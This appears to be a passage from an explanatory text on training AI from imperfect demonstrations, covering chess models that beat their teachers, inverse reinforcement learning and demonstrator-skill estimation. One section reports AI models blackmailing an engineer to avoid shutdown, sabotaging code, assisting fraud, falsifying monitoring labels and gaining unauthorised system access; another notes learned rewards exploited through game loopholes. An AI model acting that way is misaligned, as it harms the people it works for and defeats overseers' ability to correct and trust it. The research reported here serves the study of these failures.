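Correcting for flips can make a shared error worse. In the earlier example, 70% of raters choose a long, false answer over a short, true one. A company that assumes a flip rate of 20% will calculate that (0.70 − 0.20)/0.60, or 83%, of raters really prefer the false answer, and the false answer's score advantage will grow from 0.85 to 1.61. SelectiveRM would tend to discard the other 30% of labels, which are right, because they don't fit the pattern.

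## Learning from a mixture of imperfect examples

Instead of paying nurses to mark a chatbot's answers, the company could record nurses answering patients and train a model to imitate them. If the nurses make certain kinds of mistakes, the model can answer better than every nurse it learned from, even though nothing in the recordings shows which answers are right.

Suppose patients often ask how many hours to leave between doses of a tablet. The right answer is six. Each nurse gives it 60% of the time, and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. During training, the model assigns a probability $p(y)$ to every possible answer $y$. If $y$ makes up a share $f(y)$ of the recorded answers, training minimises the average loss

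$$-\sum_y f(y)\ln p(y),$$

which is smallest when $p(y) = f(y)$. With enough recordings, the model therefore learns the nurses' own proportions, mistakes included. A model that always said six hours would be more useful but a worse imitator, because it would give no chance at all to 40% of what the nurses said.

How often the trained model is right depends on how the developer draws answers from it. If the software picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the model is right 60% of the time, like the nurses. If the software always takes the most probable answer, the model is right every time. Developers can also choose something in between by setting the *temperature* $\tau$, which changes the probabilities to

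$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and a temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the commonest answer.

| Temperature | Right answers, errors spread evenly | Right answers, two of three nurses share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

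The last column covers only three nurses. One always says six hours, while the other two learned from an outdated leaflet and always say eight. Lowering the temperature shifts the model toward the answer most nurses gave in the recordings. Here that answer is wrong, so each reduction makes the model worse.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for cases where a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data. They show that plain sampling can't achieve this when all $k$ experts are equally likely to have answered any given question. The model then learns the average of the experts' behaviour, so its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

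$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

A model trained on answers from nurses who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time would be right 60% of the time, which is worse than the best nurse. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from the model at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the model's most probable answer does.

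A model can learn from a few experts, even bad ones. One nurse is enough if her mistakes are random, because the model can leave them out. Two nurses can each be wrong most of the time. Suppose the right answer is six hours, and each nurse says six 40% of the time. If one says eight the rest of the time and the other says four, the mixture is 40% six, 30% eight and 30% four, so the right answer is still the most common. Experts can also have different specialities. Suppose three nurses each know a different third of the topics perfectly and guess among five answers on the rest. Each is right only 47% of the time, but on every question the right answer makes up 47% of the mixture and each wrong answer makes up 13%, so the most common answer is always right.

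To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on game records from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in the written list of moves, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

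At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the first nearer 1450. Chess ratings are essentially Bradley–Terry scores in different units, and a 450-point lead means taking roughly 93% of the points. Even at 1450, then, the first model would have easily beaten the best players it learned from. It surpassed them only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

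Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

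This is an unusual kind of vote, because after about 15 moves almost every chess position is unique and the data contain only one player's choice. The model has to treat similar positions alike, so that moves chosen in one count as votes in another. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this in the network's internal representations, where positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. In other fields, too, the votes come from whichever examples the network groups together, and a developer can't simply list them.

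The model trained on players up to 1500 failed to improve on its data. Zhang and colleagues think the data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way, because there are things most 1500 players don't understand. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most in the data capped at 1000, less in the data capped at 1300, and least in the data capped at 1500. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the comparison leaves out most of the middle of the game. A small model playing without a board might also be unable to get far beyond 1500 whatever it learns from, which would produce the same pattern.

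Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature removes errors, but they present no evidence that it produces ideas the experts could not have had.

### Learning from specialists

If most nurses believe the outdated leaflet, a majority vote among them will give the company the wrong answer. The most common recorded answer can still be right if the nurses who know better answer more often. Suppose two of three nurses believe the leaflet and say eight hours. The third, who works in the pharmacy, correctly says six, and answers three questions about doses for every one that each of the others answers. Three of every five recorded answers will then be six hours.

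Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. They distinguish it from *skill denoising*, which is the removal of independent errors, and from *skill generalization*, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knows together. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that a model that samples from the mixture can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

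Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the examples on that question that come from $a$. So whoever knows more about a question must tend to supply more of the examples on it. Suppose nurse A is right about drugs 90% of the time and about wounds 30% of the time, and nurse B is the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, each nurse is right 60% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the examples in her own subject, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78% of the time, without any change in temperature. This condition isn't sufficient. A nurse who knew more about both subjects and supplied more of the examples in both would satisfy it, but the model would do worse than she does because it would also learn from the other nurse's answers.

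Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes on a network of facts with a realistic structure. They replaced the names with fictional ones so that a pretrained language model couldn't already know any of the answers. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs from their own partly false versions of the network, and the researchers trained models on those paragraphs.

In the denoising test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The improvement depends on having many experts. With three, the most common answer would be right only about 23% of the time, even if no two experts made the same mistake. With 100, about 20 give the correct answer, and the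 other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

In the selection test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more about those than about others. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. The test was favourable because even the least disciplined experts were five times as likely to include a fact they certainly knew as one they certainly had wrong. Abreu and colleagues also say they corrupted the unknown facts much as before, so the test may not have included a misconception that most of the experts shared.

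*Mixture of Masters* (2026) offers some evidence from real people. Its system combines chess models, each trained on one grandmaster's games. It beat otherwise identical systems whose models were trained on randomly shuffled games, so the benefit came from keeping each grandmaster's games separate, not just from having more models.

Combining knowledge from different experts was harder. One nurse may know that a certain brand of tablet contains ibuprofen, and another that people on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen, but neither can tell whether a warfarin patient can take that brand. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger model 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then tested it on two-step questions that required facts from different experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, although it had learned nearly all the individual facts. More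 varied wording raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step then needed only one expert's knowledge. The experts in this test never wrote anything false, so the results don't show how well models combine knowledge from sources that are also unreliable.

### Examples that come with a grade

If the company knows how good each nurse is, it can include that in the training data and later ask the model to answer like the best ones. Similarly, the chess model Maia-2 takes a position and a player's rating and predicts the move a player of that strength would make, even if it's a blunder.

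A model that imitates weak players may still contain the information needed to play better. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of a given rating, blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal activity into moves, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

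The experiment shows that a model can learn from weak and strong players together without losing what the strong ones know. It doesn't show a model discovering anything new, because Maia-2 could already solve these positions at its highest setting and the retraining used the best moves as labels. Poor examples do less damage when they are marked as poor. This is easy in chess, where ratings are calculated from game results. The company would need someone to grade the nurses, which brings back all the problems of the previous sections.

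### Faults that most people share

Suppose a ward has given patients the wrong tablet, and the company has recorded 100 nurses explaining this to them. Twenty do it badly in their own ways, by rambling, snapping or forgetting to apologise. Sixty-five apologise warmly but say only that "there was a mix-up". Fifteen say plainly that the ward made a mistake. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on these recordings will admit the mistake 15% of the time. At a low temperature, it will stop rambling and snapping, but it will also stop admitting the mistake.

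Denoising probably works for lapses of temper or attention, which vary from person to person, but it doesn't work for faults that come from a shared incentive, such as fear of blame, or a shared upbringing.

Selection looks more promising, but it works only if people who behave well in a situation also supply more of the examples of it, which is hard to check. The ward's complaints officer might supply most of the frank conversations, but nurses who dislike admitting mistakes might just as easily volunteer only their most polished evasions. Combining examples could also help if a model learned frankness from one nurse and tact from another. None of these methods accounts for what the nurses were trying to achieve, which is the subject of inverse reinforcement learning.

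Stories about AI may be a real example of training data with a shared fault. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, an AI working for a company learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this behavior more to the model's early training on general text than to its later training. Almost all of its later safety training consisted of ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. When the researchers gave the AI in one of these tests a name other than Claude, the model misbehaved significantly more often.

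### Whether a model learns the standard or only the examples

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of adding good examples. They generated thousands of scenarios similar to their three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), each offering the AI an unethical way to reach its goal. They kept only the responses in which the AI declined, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, and measured how often it then misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

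| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the response | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The 10,000 or so examples behind the 15% figure all showed an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation, yet training on them removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Choosing examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios, as Claude itself was.

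To get responses with reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so that the model learned to respond this way without them. The reasoning was part of the visible response, not a hidden chain of thought. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

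This is strong evidence that the content of the responses matters, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves do. In the responses that Kutasov and colleagues print, the AI refuses to cheat both with and without the extra instructions. With the instructions, it also plans to document the problem openly and raise it through proper channels, which is better conduct as well as better reasoning. An experiment that attached good, bad or no reasons to the same actions would separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the conduct.

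The examples of advice are more informative because they differ so much from the tests. A person faces the dilemma, and the AI only talks to them. One user, responsible for protecting a power grid from hackers, asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold and suggests finding out why an earlier automated response caused a blackout. This conversation would not help a model that had only memorised what to do in blackmail scenarios. Yet training on the advice examples worked about as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios resembling the tests, and it produced the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such held-out measures.

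Because of that difference, developers can check whether a model has learned a standard or only a set of examples by testing it on situations unlike any in its training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models would have seemed about equally safe if Anthropic had looked only at their blackmail scores.

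The standard in these experiments came partly from a *constitution*, a long document Anthropic had written on how Claude should think and act. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The work shows that explanations can help a model apply a written standard in new situations, but not that a model can recover an unwritten standard from flawed examples. If the constitution contained a mistake, the same method would presumably spread the mistake too.

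Other results support the idea that explicit principles carry over. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reason about written principles supplied with the prompt. On principles that were new to them, the trained models won 67% to 87% of comparisons against models carefully prompted to reflect on the same principles. They also did better in finance and medicine, which their training hadn't covered. The effects of bad examples, by contrast, seem fairly local. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that this effect weakens as prompts get further from the training examples, with distance measured by the model's internal activity before the training.

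But good stories with explanations aren't always enough. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well with one trained on the same number about AIs that choose badly. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but they scored about the same in realistic conversations and tasks, and on one benchmark the model trained on bad behaviour did better. The documents covered a narrower range of scenarios than Anthropic's, and the models had no other safety training, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

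Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Models have continued to misbehave elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs. That summer, Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also cites motivated reasoning as a cause, so models that have learned to explain good decisions can still rationalise bad ones.

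## Inferring the goal behind imperfect demonstrations

Unlike imitation, *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what people were trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to every situation or action, and an algorithm finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. The developer can then train a system to earn that reward, and the system may pursue the goal better than the demonstrators did.

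Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions that would make an observed behaviour optimal. There are always many, including one that gives every action zero reward and so makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell chose among them with rules of thumb. One of these, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favours rewards that are zero in most situations. Such a rule is an assumption the developer adds because behaviour alone can't determine which reward function is correct.

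### The noisily rational model

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. To allow for mistakes, most later methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, which is the Boltzmann model described earlier applied to sequences of actions. In situation $s$, a person chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the action leads to, now and later, and $\beta$ is again the person's reliability. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the best-known version. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a descendant of it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

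In an early application, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. As a simplified example of this kind of calculation, suppose a driver takes a toll road 82% of the time when it saves ten minutes for £2, and half the time when it saves five minutes for £2. With $\beta$ set to 1, these shares correspond to value gaps of 1.5 and 0. Only one pair of weights gives both gaps: 0.30 for each minute saved and 0.75 for each pound kept. The model then predicts that she would pay £5 to save twenty minutes about 90% of the time. A model that only copied her past choices would have no basis for this prediction, because that choice isn't in the data.

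As with ratings, random mistakes do little harm, because the better of two roads still gets the higher value. But the model treats a repeated mistake as a preference. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that a free bridge charges £2. The bridge saves two minutes, which are worth 0.60 to her, but the imaginary toll subtracts 1.50, so she crosses only 29% of the time. The data correctly list the bridge as free. If the reward function has a weight for bridges, the value that best fits her choices is −1.50, as if she disliked them. A navigation system trained on this reward would avoid every free bridge that saved less than five minutes, including bridges she has never seen, whereas a system that imitated her would repeat her mistake only at the one bridge.

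Adding a better driver may not help. Suppose one driver knows that the bridge is free and crosses it 90% of the time, and nine others never cross it. Together they cross 9% of the time, so the fitted reward is 2.3 higher for the long way round. A developer could make the informed driver's choices count for more by assigning her a higher $\beta$. But Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that, whatever values of $\beta$ the developer fixes in advance, the best-fitting reward will favour a mistake if enough demonstrators repeat it.

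### Ranking the demonstrations

The noisily rational model looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a system trained on it usually ends up about as good as the demonstrators. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, proposed a method called T-REX that asks instead why some demonstrations are better than others. Someone ranks the demonstrations, and a neural network learns a reward $r(s)$ for each situation such that better demonstrations have higher totals. The probability that demonstration $j$ beats demonstration $i$ is

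$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a demonstration's total reward as the score. A reward of zero everywhere can't explain why anyone prefers one demonstration to another, so even a single ranked pair counts against it.

A learner can also use a ranking to infer how to do better than the best demonstration. If a robot walks two, four and six metres in three attempts, and a person ranks the longer walks higher, a reward for each metre explains the ranking. Training on that reward encourages the robot to walk ten metres or a hundred. But a ranking doesn't show when more stops being better. If three recorded nurses ask a patient one, two and three questions, and the nurse who asks the most ranks highest, a reward for each question explains the ranking equally well, and a chatbot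 trained on that reward might ask forty.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained AI players. They hid the on-screen score from the reward network but used the true scores to rank the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, a second paper that year by Brown, Goo and Niekum, removed the need for a person to rank anything. Its method, D-REX, trains a model to imitate the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of the model's actions with random ones. It ranks the results by assuming that more randomness means worse play, and passes that ranking to T-REX. The table compares each method's average score, taken from the best of three training runs, with the score of the best demonstration it learned from.

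| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX test | T-REX | Best demonstration, D-REX test | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of its eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, two of which involved simulated robots. T-REX also tolerated ranking mistakes in up to about 15% of pairs on a simulated hopping robot. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their majority choices were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

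Extrapolating from demonstrations can miss the demonstrators' goal, even when the system far outscores them. In Pong, T-REX learned to favour long games without a clear winner, because the better demonstrations featured long games. In Q*bert, its learned reward was a poor guide to good play, and its high score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. In the same game, D-REX found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

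Brown and colleagues give a condition under which a system trained on a learned reward is certain to beat its demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true reward between the best possible behaviour and the demonstrations, so the demonstrator must leave enough room for improvement. On the right, $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained system's behaviour is from the best, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes each later step count slightly less. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the largest error is 0.01, the last term is 0.4. If each step earns between 0 and 1, no behaviour can earn more than 20 in total. An error of 0.5 in a single situation, even one that nobody visited, raises the last term to 20, so the guarantee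 no longer applies.

An incomplete ranking can mislead even when every comparison in it is correct. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, of which *a* is the best. One demonstrator always chooses *a*, two choose *b* almost every time, and one always chooses *c*. The only comparisons rank each of the other three demonstrators above the one who chooses *c*. If the two demonstrators who favour *b* choose it 95% of the time and *a* the other 5%, the best-fitting reward goes entirely to *b*, because *b* wins more comparisons. Comparing these two with the demonstrator who always chooses *a* would correct this.

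D-REX has a further problem with habits. If a nurse always tells patients that "there was a mix-up", random changes to her behaviour will make her say it less often. The phrase will then be most common in the recordings that D-REX ranks highest, so the learned reward will favour it.

### Using limits on how wrong people are

Kim and colleagues need only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, so they don't model how people make mistakes. Their method keeps the reward functions that satisfy all the limits.

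They describe behaviour by a list $d$ of how often a person takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, which fixes their scale. The average reward for behaviour $d$ is $r^\top d$, the sum of each action's reward times its frequency. The shortfall of that behaviour is

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{d'} r^\top d' - r^\top d.$$

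If demonstrator $k$ behaves according to $d^k$ and has the limit $\epsilon^k$, the surviving rewards form the *feasible set*

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{r : \text{SubOpt}(r,d^k) \le \epsilon^k \text{ for every } k\}.$$

Suppose drivers can take routes *a*, *b* or *c*, whose true rewards are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Beth takes *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40%. Carl takes *a* 60% of the time and *c* 40%. Each earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is 0.16 less than someone who always takes *a*. The developer doesn't know the rewards, but correctly states that neither driver falls more than 0.2 short of the best possible average.

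| Candidate reward for *a*, *b*, *c* | Beth's shortfall | Carl's shortfall | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (the truth) | 0.16 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | No |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |

Beth's behaviour fits a reward that makes *b* the best route, but Carl never takes *b*, so under that reward he would do much worse than the limit allows. Two drivers with different weaknesses therefore rule out more rewards than two drivers with the same weakness. The flat reward in the third row still fits any set of drivers, because it makes every route equally good. The reward in the last row also fits both drivers, although it makes *a* the worst route.

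Kim and colleagues choose the surviving reward that scores the average demonstrator furthest above a *baseline*, a behaviour known or assumed to be much worse. If the baseline is a driver who picks routes at random, the chosen reward is 0.67 for *a* and 0.17 for each of the others, which is close to the truth. This rules out the flat reward because it gives the demonstrators and the baseline the same score. Developers can also add constraints, such as a minimum gap between a better demonstrator and a worse one.

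### When the limits are enough

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the feasible set. It shrinks the set only if the new demonstrator would be further from optimal than the stated limit under some reward still in the set. For Carl, the reward of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 is one such reward.

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the set comes to the rewards that make the truly best behaviour, $d^*$, optimal. Both assume that the stated limits don't exclude any of the target rewards. Both measure the error by the largest shortfall of $d^*$ under any surviving reward:

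$$\text{Gap} = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)} \text{SubOpt}(r,d^*).$$

If the gap is zero, the best behaviour is optimal under every surviving reward. In the example with Beth and Carl, the gap is 1/3, because the last reward in the table gives *b* and *c* that much more than *a*.

One theorem covers demonstrators who are nearly perfect, individually or on average:

$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \left\{ \lVert d-d^*\rVert_1 + \epsilon \right\}.$$

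The minimum is over all the demonstrators and all weighted mixtures of them, where a mixture's limit is the average of its demonstrators' limits, using the same weights. The first term adds up the differences between the demonstrator's or mixture's behaviour and the best behaviour. With a driver who took *a* 95% of the time and had a limit of 0.05, the gap would be at most 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. Any mixture of Beth and Carl gives a bound of 0.8 + 0.2, or 1.0, which adds no information because no shortfall can exceed 1.

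The other theorem doesn't need anyone to be nearly perfect. It says that the gap is at most $\delta$ if, for every reward $\tilde r$ that makes the best behaviour fall short by more than $\delta$, there are a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal such that

$$(\tilde r-r')^\top(d^*-d^k) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon^k-\delta \le \text{SubOpt}(r',d^k) \le \epsilon^k.$$

For every seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose behaviour rules it out. That person's shortfall from the best behaviour must already be close to the stated limit under some correct reward, and must be large enough under the wrong reward to exceed the limit.

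Carl's demonstrations rule out the reward of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 in this way, taking $\delta$ as 0.1. Under rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which make *a* the best route, he falls 0.10 short. Under the wrong reward, he falls 0.16 short of someone who always takes *a*, and that person falls another 0.20 short of the best, so his total shortfall is 0.36, well over his limit. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to rule out all the wrong rewards. In practice, nobody can check whether a group of demonstrators does this without knowing the best behaviour, which is what the developer is trying to find.

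### Testing the method on specialists

Kim and colleagues tested both theorems on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that moved the traveller somewhere else. In one version, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was perfect. In the other, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and behaved as if the other 19 didn't exist. The table shows how far the best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

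| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 person | Feasible set, 20 people | Noisily rational, 1 person | Noisily rational, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result in the second row is more impressive. Wherever ignoring a portal was a mistake, 19 of the 20 demonstrators made that mistake, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The noisily rational model barely improved with more demonstrators because it fitted the habits of the whole group. For each portal, the feasible set benefited from the one demonstrator who knew about it.

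Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a series of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single randomly chosen tool name in it. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. With the noisily rational model, the average was 32.3%, worse than guessing.

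The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The method was given a baseline solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, so it had information about which behaviour was bad that the noisily rational model didn't have. The demonstrators were also artificial, with areas of knowledge that didn't overlap, whereas real nurses have more gaps in common.

### When the limits are wrong

The developer has to choose the limits, and the result depends on that choice. If the developer sets Beth's and Carl's limits at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the true reward is excluded, because both drivers fall 0.16 short under it. Nothing reveals the mistake, since the flat reward is always feasible and the feasible set is therefore never empty. The selection rule now returns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which still ranks *a* first but understates its advantage. Limits that are too loose have the opposite problem of admitting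 wrong rewards. At 0.4, the reward of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 is feasible again.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking how well the result performs on validation data and how badly it violates the constraints. But judging performance requires a trustworthy measure of success, which the developer may not have.

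The method can learn from one well-informed person among twenty, but it can still fail when everyone shares an error, even if the limits are correct. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and every driver takes *b* 80% of the time and *a* 20%. Each driver's average reward is 0.16 below the best possible, and the developer sets the limit at exactly 0.16. This limit doesn't rule out the true reward, and the drivers earn more than someone choosing at random (0.44 against 0.33). But the selection rule picks the remaining reward that most favours what the drivers do, which is 0.1, 0.9 and 0. A system trained on it will always take *b*, even though *a* has the higher true reward.

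### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate demonstrators' skill from the demonstrations themselves. It assumes there are two ways of acting, one optimal and one not, and that demonstrator $i$ follows the optimal one in a share $\alpha_i$ of their recorded actions. The method trains a classifier to guess who took each action. If Ann is more skilled than Bob, actions that look like Ann's are more likely to be good. The method scores the actions using the current skill estimates, then updates the estimates using the scores, much as Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating labels and error rates.

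It also has the same mirror-image problem, so it may mistake the worst demonstrator for the best. Pan and colleagues fix this by asking an expert to check a few actions, and in their tests one was enough. The method can then correct mistakes that all the demonstrators make, provided that some make them more often than others. If everyone is equally skilled, it cannot distinguish the two ways of acting.

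The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, using six artificial demonstrators that mixed the actions of a fully trained system with those of an early version. When the demonstrators' skill ranged from 10% to 90%, the average error in the estimates was below 0.4 percentage points. A four-legged robot trained with the method scored 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method and 5,660 for a system trained on only the optimal actions.

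When all the demonstrators were poor, with skill between 5% and 15%, the method overestimated them, putting their skill between 15% and 25% for the four-legged robot. At first, only 43% to 79% of the actions it classed as optimal were optimal, depending on the robot. The method kept learning while the robot practised, which raised these figures to between 88% and almost 100%, and the four-legged robot scored 5,932.

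This second stage requires setting the share of actions to treat as optimal, and the researchers set it to the true share. When they set it to 20% instead of the correct 10%, the four-legged robot's score fell to 1,757. A developer with real recordings wouldn't know the true share, so a setting that is too low is safer than one that is too high. The tests also matched the method's assumption that everyone's bad actions come from a single source, whereas real people have different bad habits.

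### Asking for better demonstrations

Sometimes the demonstrations don't cover something that matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to show that they do.

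To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own $\beta$. The probability of a demonstration $\tau$ becomes

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the probability. Someone who doesn't care and someone who isn't paying attention both give a product of zero, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish them.

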